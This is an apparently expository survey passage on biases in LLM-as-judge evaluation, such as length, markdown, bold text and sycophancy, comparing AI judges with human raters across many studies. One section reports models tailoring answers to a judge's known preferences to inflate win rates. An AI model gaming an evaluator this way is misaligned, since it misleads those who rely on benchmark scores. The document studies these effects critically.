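Judges may reward length because longer answers contain more information. To test this, Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that an evaluator accepts the answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, regardless of length. Information mass is the amount of information the answer contains given the prompt. They estimate it with conditional entropy, a statistical measure that does not increase when text is repeated. They hypothesize that the quality a judge perceives rises with the sum of the two.

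In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo produced several kinds of answers to the AlpacaEval instructions and judged them against its ordinary ones. Copying an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won, as did biased, illogical and toxic ones. Answers that covered the relevant points in more detail won 66% of the time, while concise answers won 16%.

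The judge penalized obvious padding, but it may still have given useful detail the wrong weight. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer that discussed the question for hundreds of words, while human evaluators preferred a much shorter one.

Even relevant detail had diminishing returns. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write answers in five length ranges and compared them with the usual baseline answers, which average 364 words.

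| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Length control worked well for the first four ranges, which differ by 50 points in raw win rate but by only about 10 after the correction. But the longest answers received the lowest corrected score, even though they came from the same model as the others.

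Hu and colleagues object more generally that length control discards something people want. They wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, and 25 professionals and researchers from the tech industry helped judge the results. Evaluators preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers written with this prompt over the baseline 66.7% of the time. The raw win rate was close, at 70.2%, while the length-controlled rate was 49.4%. But length control is not designed to predict which answer people will choose, so the length-controlled rate should differ from the evaluators' rate if they value the extra detail.

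An alternative method, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. One experiment used it to check how much models really gain from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the answers of the open TÜLU 2 models 39–45% longer.

| TÜLU 2 model | AlpacaEval win rate before and after DPO | AdapAlpaca win rate before and after DPO |
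|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

Matching the lengths removed between 16% and 32% of the gain from DPO, measured in percentage points. But the win rates start from different levels, and a one-point gain is proportionally larger at 4% than at 8%. Measured in log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, matching removed between a third and almost half of the gain. More than half of the gain remains on either scale, although the matching is rough because the length ranges are 200 words wide.

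### Style compared with correctness and safety

A judge that rewards useful detail could still give too little weight to its accuracy. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, along with an overall preference. They did not specify how to weigh the criteria. Across four judges, the models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

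These correlations do not prove that style determined the verdicts. The same judge gave all the scores, and a judge that favored an answer for its content might also have rated its style highly. Most of the models also had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could not have explained much of the difference between them.

In a second, more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of a small Llama 3 model that had scored above a version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, and measured how much of its score it lost. GPT-4o-mini made most of the changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim, and also judged the altered answers. To test the effect of factual errors, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer.

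| Change to the answers | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with few synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

A judge that penalizes brevity almost five times as much as a serious factual error is hard to defend. Sarcasm and the factual error are not quite comparable, however, because the sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected only one fact. The instructions for the sarcastic version also asked for an "obnoxious and irritating tone", which many people would dislike. The experiment cannot show that these priorities are specific to AI judges without human verdicts on the same edited answers.

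The judge may also have tolerated some errors simply because it missed them. Spotting a wrong fact requires knowledge of the subject, whereas sarcasm is obvious from the first line. If the judge did miss errors, a more knowledgeable judge or a fact-checking tool would help, but new instructions about how to weigh style would not.

Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety that have known answers. They tested three Llama 3 models on it before and after DPO. For the model trained on a dataset called Magpie, the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9 and its instruction-following score from 36.6 to 38.5, but its world-knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two models also gained on Arena-Hard and lost world knowledge, while their safety scores barely changed.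 Gains on an AI-judged leaderboard were therefore a poor guide to how much these models had improved elsewhere.

Human-voted rankings have a milder version of this problem. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two sets of tests with known answers. Arena's human votes had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 with the same tests. Eight models are too few to establish the size of the gap. Arena-Hard also correlated much more strongly with Arena, at 0.81, than with either set of tests.

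### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2026 give very different results for the same models, so it is unclear whether the length effect has shrunk in newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, but caution that they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length bias. They also suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it.

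The study's older judges are a reason to doubt that newer judges have overcome a strong length bias. If they had, one would expect the bias to show up in GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, which came out within about six months of AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo judge. But the correlations with length for those two models were just 0.003 and 0.008. The low figures may instead reflect the pairs of answers or the measure. Longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge might show some correlation with length.

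*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Soumik, preference for the longer answer | Norman and colleagues, correlation with length |
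|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

Soumik's test is better suited to detecting a bias because he tried to keep the content equal, although 50 pairs is a small sample. His results suggest that length bias depends heavily on the judge, since some models still favor length and others are indifferent to it or slightly opposed. He found that every judge except Llama favored markdown more strongly than length, so a leaderboard that corrects only for length could miss the larger bias.

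*AudioJudge* (2025) reports that AI judges of spoken answers also favor length. Every audio model it tested tended to choose the longer of two recordings that had been rated equally good. This barely changed the ranking of the competing models, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favor any particular model.

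## The same answers judged by people and by AI

AlpacaEval tested various AI judges on about 650 pairs of answers that crowd workers had already voted on. The pairs came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project by the same developers, and each pair had one answer from one of 22 models and one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Four workers from a pool of 16 voted on each pair.

The table shows how often each evaluator chose the longer answer when the two differed in length by more than 30 characters. Agreement is how often a single verdict matched the majority of the crowd workers (for a worker, the majority of the other three). Inconsistency is how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three other verdicts on the same pair. Those three came from other workers when the evaluator was a worker, and from repeat runs when it was an AI judge.

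| Evaluator | Chose the longer answer | Agreement with human majority | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 64% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 60% | 66.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 68% | 69.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4, LMSYS prompt | 74% | 65.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude | 66% | 65.3% | 18.5% |
| ChatGPT | 59% | 57.3% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 67.5% | 8.2% |
| Rule: always pick the longer answer | 100% | 62.2% | 0% |

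GPT-4 chose the longer answer 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the prompt. Under the AlpacaFarm prompt, it picks the better answer directly and judges five pairs at once, while under the LMSYS prompt it scores each answer out of ten. People chose the longer answer 64% of the time, so whether GPT-4 favors length more than people do depends on the prompt. Llama 3 70B chose it 79% of the time, well above the human rate. The results for lists are also mixed. When only one answer contained a list, people chose that answer 61% of the time, AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge 69% and Claude 58%.

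The rule in the last row considers only length, yet it matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a person. AlpacaEval's developers take this as a sign that the crowd had a strong length bias, although they suspect their annotation process more than human taste in general. The longer answers may also have been better, since AlpacaFarm capped answers at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, and extra length tends to be most useful among short answers. Because of that cap, these figures are weak evidence of how people and judges would treat a 900-word answer.

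### How random votes can hide a bias

The crowd workers were much less consistent than most of the judges, which makes the percentages hard to compare. Suppose a rater prefers the longer answer 70% of the time when paying attention, but votes at random in 30% of cases. The rater will choose the longer answer in

0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.64

or 64% of all pairs, exactly the crowd's figure. A careful rater with a 64% preference for length would produce the same number.

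AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for this, but their inconsistency figures allow a rough correction. If all the workers would reach the same verdict on a pair when voting carefully, and chance reverses a fixed share of their votes, a reversal rate of 26% would produce the inconsistency of 34.3%. If p is the rate at which careful voters would prefer the longer answer, the observed rate is 0.26 + p(1 − 2 × 0.26), and setting this to 0.64 gives a p of about 79%. The same calculation gives 74% for GPT-4 with the AlpacaEval prompt and 84% for Llama 3 70B. On these assumptions, people favored length more than GPT-4 did, the opposite of what the raw figures suggest.

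The assumptions are probably too strong, because people also disagree when they want different things from an answer, and that disagreement is not an error to remove. The true figure for careful workers could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 79%. Still, the amount of noise is consistent with the developers' own practice. AlpacaEval has an option to imitate the variability of human raters, and its suggested setting reverses a quarter of the judge's labels.

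A change to another GPT-4 judge shows the effect. With a prompt from a project called Aviary, a high randomness setting and a fixed order of answers, the judge chose the longer answer 70% of the time. After the developers lowered the randomness and shuffled the order, it chose the longer answer 73% of the time, and its agreement with people rose from 69.1% to 69.8%. The underlying model was the same, but reducing the noise made its preference for longer answers more visible.

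### How Bridge compares people and judges

How often people or an AI judge choose the longer answer also depends on features that tend to come with length, such as formatting and detail. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bridge, a statistical method that estimates how people and a judge differ on many features at once.

Bridge assumes that people have an underlying score for each pair, Z_h, which is higher the more they prefer the second answer to the first. The judge's score, Z_j, follows the human score except where certain features push it away:

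Z_j = β·Z_h + γ₁x₁ + … + γₖxₖ

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, measured in standard deviations. β scales the human score to the judge's. Each γ shows how much more the judge favors that feature than people do, and is negative when people favor it more.

Neither score is directly observable, so the method takes three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie. For OpenAI's models, the researchers read these probabilities from the model's output. For the other judges, they collected 50 verdicts on each pair, with reasoning, and counted the results.
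2. Convert the probabilities into the score Z_j, using an ordered logistic model. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow ties.
3. Rearrange the equation to Z_h = (Z_j − γ₁x₁ − … − γₖxₖ)/β, and find the values of β and the γs that best predict how people actually voted.

In effect, the last step takes pairs with the same judge score and checks whether people chose the longer answer more often than that score predicts. If they did, the gap for length is negative.

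Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to 5,000 randomly chosen single-prompt battles from Arena. They measured 47 features, including word count, markdown, reading level, sentiment and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of qualities such as creativity. They then merged closely related features, which left 37. The length feature, for example, combines the numbers of words, characters, sentences and distinct words.

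The main analysis used six judges, and a further test added GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge. The three gaps that stood out appear below. All three are statistically distinguishable from zero after a correction for testing many features.

| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.90 | −0.55 | +0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
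| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

According to these estimates, people favored length and creativity more than any AI judge did, and favored bold text less. There was no clear gap for headers or lists.

The length result is partly due to the instructions given to three of the judges, Selene, Prometheus and Llama. Their prompt, based on Arena-Hard's, includes an instruction to consider whether an answer is concise. But the OpenAI judges received a prompt based on AlpacaEval's, with no such instruction, and one of them, GPT-4.1-nano, has the largest gap of all.

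Maia Polo and colleagues also used BigGen Bench, where people had graded 2,780 single answers on a five-point scale with detailed criteria for each prompt. People again favored length more than the judges did, with gaps from −0.39 to −0.83, but the gaps for bold text were all close to zero. The judges' extra preference for bold may therefore appear mainly when they must pick a winner without specific criteria. However, four of the six main judges clearly gave more credit than people for code blocks, and three did so for the number of paragraphs and line breaks.

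Maia Polo and colleagues also split the Arena queries into technical and non-technical ones. No gap was statistically significant for technical queries after the correction, and they suggest that people and judges differ mainly on subjective questions. The estimates give little support for this. For GPT-4.1, the length gap was −0.60 on technical queries and −0.55 on the others, so the result may have lost significance only because each group had less data, a limitation they acknowledge.

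### Why Bridge and length control point in different directions

Length control improved AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena, which suggested that its judge gave length too much weight, but Bridge suggests that judges give it too little. A difference between judges can't explain the conflict, because GPT-4 Turbo shows the same gap as the others.

Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to the unit of comparison. Bridge compares verdicts on individual pairs of answers, while the length-control result compares rankings of whole models. They consider comparing individual pairs a more direct and reliable way to draw conclusions about bias.

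A method can agree with people on individual answers but still rank models differently. AlpacaEval's rule of picking the longer answer matched individual human verdicts almost as well as a person did, but its ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. The comparison covers just nine models, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Such a difference is easy to explain, though, because the longer answer to a given question may be the more complete one, but a model that writes long answers to every question is not necessarily better.

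An AI judge could reward length less than people do in a typical pair and still overrate the wordiest models. For example, people might value extra length only when it helps answer the question, while the judge gives a small bonus to every longer answer. If each model is compared with the same fixed baseline, that bonus would help a wordy model on every prompt. This is only one possible explanation, and the studies also used different prompts and answers.

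If people value length more than AI judges do, removing the effect of length from a judge's verdicts could make them less like human ones. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who wants a judge to match people should correct only the difference between the two. That is sound advice for that goal, but such a correction would preserve any length bias that people and judges share.

### An unreliable judge can seem indifferent to length

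Bridge's length result is less convincing than it looks because the model assumes that its 37 features account for every systematic difference between the judge's score and the human one. But the judge's score also depends on things that don't affect people and that the features don't capture. These add noise to the judge's score, and that noise can appear in the results as a difference in how people and the judge value length.

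A constructed example, which is not in the paper, makes the problem clear. Let Q be the difference in quality between two answers and L the difference in length. People and the judge give length exactly the same weight, 0.4, but the judge's score contains an additional random term, E:

Z_h = Q + 0.4L

Z_j = Q + 0.4L + E

Q, L and E are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the noise is as large as the quality signal. The correct gap for length is zero.

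Bridge has to predict the human score from the judge's score and the length difference. Subtracting 0.4L from the judge's score leaves Q + E. Since half of its variance is noise, the best estimate of Q is half of what remains. The best prediction of the human score is therefore

0.4L + ½(Z_j − 0.4L) = 0.5Z_j + 0.2L

Bridge's own equation predicts the human score as (1/β)Z_j − (γ/β)L. Matching the two gives 1/β = 0.5, so β = 2, and −γ/2 = 0.2, so γ = −0.4. The method reports that people favor length more than the judge does, although both weigh it equally. (Bridge fits a logistic model to votes rather than a straight line to scores, but this changes both coefficients by about the same factor, so γ stays close to −0.4.)

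This happens because the regression gives less weight to an unreliable score. That includes the part of the score that correctly reflected length, so the regression compensates by giving length extra weight separately. It then looks as if people cared more about length than the judge did.

More generally, if people give length the weight w_h, the judge gives it w_j, and quality makes up a share r of the variance left in the judge's score after removing length, the reported gap is

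γ = w_j − w_h/r

If r is one half, Bridge would report no gap when the judge weighs length twice as heavily as people do. If the judge's weight were 0.7 and people's were 0.4, Bridge would report a gap of −0.1. The judge would appear to favor length slightly less than people do, even though it favors it much more.

The paper's checks do not address this problem. In one, Maia Polo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the human ratings, then subtracted a penalty for bold text, headers or lists from the same model's scores. Bridge recovered the size of each penalty, but the ratings and the scores came from the same model, so the judge had no independent noise. Another simulation tested a different kind of error by making the relationship between the features and the judge's score curved. The estimated gaps stayed accurate unless the curve was extreme.

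The results look somewhat like what noise would produce. For all seven judges, the creativity gap is between 59% and 68% of the length gap, and both gaps are largest for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, and smallest for GPT-4.1 itself. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges have similar biases because of similar training, but all seven regressions also predict the same human votes. If the judges' scores are noisy, each regression will partly measure how much people like length and creativity, and this will look like the judge undervaluing them.

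Besides noise, more extreme scoring could explain the larger gaps. Each gap is in units of the judge's own score, so a judge that gives more extreme probabilities will have larger gaps for every feature.

The size of the noise is unknown, so the length gap may still be real, with AI judges caring less about length than Arena's voters do. Replacing the judge with a second group of people could test this. With enough votes on each pair to estimate a score, comparing two random halves of the same crowd should give a gap of zero, and any negative gap for length would show how much noise contributes. AlpacaEval's four votes per pair would allow a crude version of this test.

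### Why the result for bold text is stronger

The same formula makes the bold result more credible. If people like bold text at all, noise makes judges appear to like it less, relative to people, than they really do. Bridge still found that all seven judges like bold text more than people do, so noise of this kind would have made that difference look smaller than it is. LMSYS's 2024 analysis of Arena votes suggests that people do like bold text, since it found a slightly positive effect after controlling for length, headers and lists.

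The main remaining concern is that bold text and length overlap, since features can still have a correlation of up to 0.7 after merging. Bridge also assumes that the effect of length is linear, so a 400-word difference counts the same between two short answers as between two long ones. If people's preference for length levels off, as the French votes suggest, Bridge will predict too many human votes for very long answers. The regression could compensate by giving bold text a negative weight in the human votes, which Bridge would report as AI judges favoring bold more than people do.

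Maia Polo and colleagues note that their framework can include curved effects, which would help with this problem, and that their data are observational, so the gaps are associations, not causes. For now, the extra preference for bold text is the better supported of the two style differences, but the evidence for it comes from pairwise verdicts in a single dataset.

### Separate preferences for people and models

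Bridge uses the judge's score to predict human votes. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead analyzes the choices of Arena voters and of each of 32 language models separately, then compares the results. A different team developed Arena-Hard.

Li and colleagues selected about 5,200 single-prompt battles from an early Arena dataset, leaving out ties, and balanced them across types of request. They showed each model the two answers in both orders, asked which better addressed the user's query, and averaged the results. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate every answer on 28 properties, such as clarity, friendliness, richness of information and freedom from errors, and measured a 29th, length, by counting words.

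For each property, the researchers recorded whether the first answer was better (+1), equal (0) or worse (−1) than the second. They then fitted a logistic regression to these values, separately for each evaluator and type of request, to estimate a weight for each property. They expressed each weight as the probability that an answer wins if it is better on that property and equal on all others. A probability of 50% means that the property has no effect on the evaluator's choice.

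For each of nine groups of requests, the paper lists the three answer properties that people and GPT-4 Turbo favored most and the three they favored least. Length was in people's top three for advice, factual questions and conversation, and it came first for conversation. Good formatting was in their top three for advice and for queries that expressed an opinion. Neither property was in GPT-4 Turbo's top three for any group. It mostly favored answers that were clear, informative and free of severe errors. People and GPT-4 Turbo had the same top three for creative writing and for everyday tasks.

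Random voting affects these rankings less than it affects the AlpacaEval rates. Careless votes move all the human weights toward 50% by roughly the same proportion, so their order stays much the same. This shift may also partly explain why GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were generally stronger than people's.

Another problem is that GPT-4 Turbo both judged the answers and rated most of their properties. If it rates an answer as having a severe error, it will probably also vote against that answer, whether or not the error is real. Its votes will therefore appear to depend heavily on errors. People may have noticed different errors, so the same ratings will explain their votes less well. The analysis could then attribute to length, the only property measured by counting, some of the effect of qualities that people noticed and GPT-4 Turbo rated differently.

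The results for errors are consistent with this concern. The table shows how likely an answer was to win if it had fewer errors of a given kind, all else being equal.

| Evaluator | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of the other 31 models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

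Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models. For severe errors, however, GPT-4 Turbo is far more sensitive than people and the other models, while the best of the other models is only slightly more sensitive than people. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the strongest models at the time and may have been better at finding errors, but it was also the model that had identified them. Four of the researchers checked a sample of its work and agreed with 85% of the errors it had reported.

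The clearest difference related to confidence was in how people and GPT-4 Turbo judged answers that admit their limits. Admitting limits was among people's three least favored properties in all nine groups, but among GPT-4 Turbo's in only two. People may prefer answers that sound sure of themselves. But a chatbot that admits its limits has often failed to do what the user asked, especially when the request was unsafe, which is where people disliked such answers most. The finding therefore does not show that people would rate a complete answer lower for expressing some uncertainty.

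In the 388 requests where the user had taken a side, people most preferred answers that supported their opinions, while GPT-4 Turbo most preferred answers without severe errors. An AI judge could correct for this human bias but still have other biases of its own.

### Where the models' preferences come from

Li and colleagues also compared base models, trained only to predict text, with chat versions of the same models, trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. The preferences of nine of the ten base models had average correlations of between 0.84 and 0.96 with those of their chat versions. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose choices were too inconsistent for the regression to explain well.

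Much of what these judges favored therefore seems to have come from the text the models were first trained on, which people mostly wrote, rather than from later training on human or AI preferences. But the chat versions were much more decisive. For the largest Llama 2, the average difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts was 0.68 for the base model and 4.06 for the chat versions. A weak preference can affect a leaderboard more if the judge acts on it consistently, even if the order of its preferences stays the same.

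### Adapting answers to each evaluator

To test whether models could exploit these preferences, Li and colleagues prompted four models to write answers with the three properties that a given evaluator favored most, or the three it favored least, for each type of request. The evaluator then compared these answers with AlpacaEval's baseline answers. Two of the researchers were the human judges, for a sample of 80 instructions. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points, first for the most favored properties and then for the least favored.

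| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | +12.9 / −3.2 | −0.6 / −5.1 | +3.8 / −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | +14.5 / −2.0 | +0.7 / −0.4 | 0.0 / −5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +28.8 / −0.7 | +2.8 / −3.1 | +1.3 / −20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +31.9 / +2.0 | +0.8 / −27.9 | 0.0 / −15.0 |

When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, tailoring GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the judge's preferences raised their win rate from 50% to 82%. The same strategy gained almost nothing when GPT-4 Turbo or people judged, but both could still penalize answers with properties they disliked, sometimes heavily.

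The human results are imprecise because a single answer changes the score by 1.25 points. The two researchers who judged the answers also knew the study's purpose, so they were not typical voters. The instructions affected more than style, because the favored properties included accuracy and detail. Even so, the gain a model could make differed far more between the two AI judges than between GPT-4 Turbo and people. A large gain with one AI judge is therefore weak evidence of how the same strategy would do with AI judges in general or with human voters.

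## Experiments that change length, formatting or confidence

Votes on existing answers can show that style correlates with winning, but not that it causes the win. An experiment can test causation by asking evaluators to choose between an answer and a version of it that is longer, more formatted or more confident. If people and AI judges see the same pairs, the experiment also shows whether the judges give style more weight than people do.

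### Why an edit supports a causal claim

Let V(c, s) be the score that an evaluator gives an answer with content c and style s. On an arena, the two answers usually differ in both, so the difference in their scores has two parts:

V(c₁, s₁) − V(c₂, s₂) = [V(c₁, s₁) − V(c₁, s₂)] + [V(c₁, s₂) − V(c₂, s₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of style, and the second is the effect of content. A regression on votes can account for each model's average strength, but this does not fully remove the second bracket. If a model uses lists mainly when it has several good points to make, its answers with lists will be better than its other answers, and the regression will wrongly attribute some of that difference to the lists. In an edited pair, c₁ and c₂ are the same, so the second bracket is zero and any consistent preference must come from the change in style.

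The hard part is changing only one thing. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answer, and it may also fix a typo, drop a caveat or smooth out a clumsy sentence. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduce this problem with a method called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice:

1. A language model answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon.
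3. It rewrites the result to take that feature out again.
4. Evaluators compare the versions from steps 2 and 3.

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any polish it adds to every text should appear in both. The comparison leaves out the original answer, which lacks that polish.

A preference for one version may still be justified, so people's choices on the same pairs serve as the baseline for the AI judges.

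### Markdown and plain prose

One small study compared how people and AI judges respond to changes in formatting. Soumik, whose tests of length bias were discussed earlier, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 answers in both markdown and plain prose, with the same content. Soumik and a volunteer then read 30 of these pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use.

The last column of the table leaves out ties and shows how often each evaluator chose markdown when it made a choice.

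| Evaluator | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| Annotator B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both annotators | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown more often than the annotators did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4o chose it three points less often than the annotators, but at the same rate when ties are left out. Llama's gap was the smallest of the four only because it called a tie on almost a quarter of the pairs, which the annotators never did. When Llama did choose a side, it nearly always chose markdown.

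This comparison includes very little human data. Soumik puts the margin of error on the 57% at about 13 points. At the top of that range, people would choose markdown 70% of the time, which is still 27 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate but only three points below Llama's raw rate. The margin is also calculated as if the 60 verdicts were a random sample, but they come from two people whose rates differed by 13 points and who agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik excluded the votes of a third volunteer, who had picked the first response every time. The results are good evidence that some judges favor markdown more than these two readers did, but they are not much evidence of what readers in general prefer.

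The annotators and the model judges may also have received the text in different forms. The annotators saw headings, bullets and bold type rendered on a screen. A language model normally receives markdown as text with symbols such as asterisks, so it can't benefit from a page that is easier to scan.

On the full set of 50 pairs, shown in both orders, the judges' preference between markdown and prose varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown in every math comparison. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned clearly toward prose. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real readability advantage on technical questions. This is plausible, but he does not break down the human choices by subject. People might want markdown for math as much as the judges do, in which case the gap between people and judges would lie mostly in the other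 subjects.

The size of the preference also depended on the judge's instructions. Soumik's style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. When he asked the judges to reason step by step before choosing, Claude's score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But Claude scored 0.73 when he combined this reasoning with a list of criteria in a longer prompt and checked each verdict with the answers in both orders.

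### How text length changes the measured preference

A judge's measured preference for markdown can also depend on the length of the formatted text. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, found this through a programming mistake. He wanted to compare AI judges in Turkish and English, but a five-token limit meant for the judges' replies also applied to a model writing the Turkish test answers, cutting them off after about two words.

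To measure style bias, Ballı showed each judge the same answer twice, once as plain text and once with a bullet in front of it, and asked which version was more faithful to the source. A judge that ignored formatting should have had no reason to choose either. The table shows how often each judge chose the bulleted version.

| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
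|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek preferred plain text when the answer was very short and the bullet when it was longer. GLM's preference for the bullet became weaker, while Gemini hardly ever chose it. Ballı had compared short answers in both languages, since answers in the English benchmark he used also average about two words. He had at first read the judges' similar overall style scores in the two languages as a sign that the preference did not depend on language.

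The test has weaknesses. Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order. A judge that resolves every tie by picking the first answer would score either 0% or 100%, so Gemini's 0% may have nothing to do with bullets. The long answers were all in Turkish and came from a different model than the short Turkish ones, so length was not the only difference. Putting a bullet before a two-word answer is also an unusual use of markdown.

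These figures are therefore a poor guide to how the three judges would treat ordinary formatted answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash never chose the version with the bullet on the longer texts, while Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Flash chose markdown 90% of the time. The models may really differ, but one study added a single bullet and the other formatted whole answers. A number for "markdown bias" is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text and the kind of formatting. This is less of a problem for Soumik's main comparison because his annotators and judges chose between the same texts.

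### Padding, lists, jargon and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of people and models on edited answers. They used RATE to vary five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote answers to 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena.

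For every feature except vagueness, three workers from the online platform Prolific chose the better version of each pair or called a tie, and the majority vote counted as the human verdict. The models were four open reward models and three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The table shows how often people and the reward models chose the version with more of each feature. The last column shows the share of pairs with a clear majority on which all three workers agreed, calculated from the published agreement rates.

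| Feature added | People | Reward models | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 90% | 42% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower | 22% |
| Length | 34% | 60% | 16% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | 32% |

People and the reward models preferred structured answers about equally, so replacing these reward models with people would not have removed the advantage of a list. But people usually rejected longer answers and answers with jargon, while the reward models favored longer answers and showed almost no preference on jargon.

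The three AI judges also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness. In how often they chose the edited version, they differed most clearly on sycophancy. They chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and slightly under 50% for the reward models. An AI judge and a reward model can therefore have quite different biases, even though both are used in place of human raters.

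Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs, which they call miscalibration. For the reward models, this rate averaged 39.4% and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. These figures are harder to interpret because the human votes are noisy. On length, the three workers were unanimous on 14 of 89 pairs, or 16%. Three people choosing at random between two responses would agree 25% of the time, though somewhat less often if they could also call a tie, as these workers could. With votes this close, another three workers might well have reversed many of the majorities, so even a very good model would often seem to be wrong.

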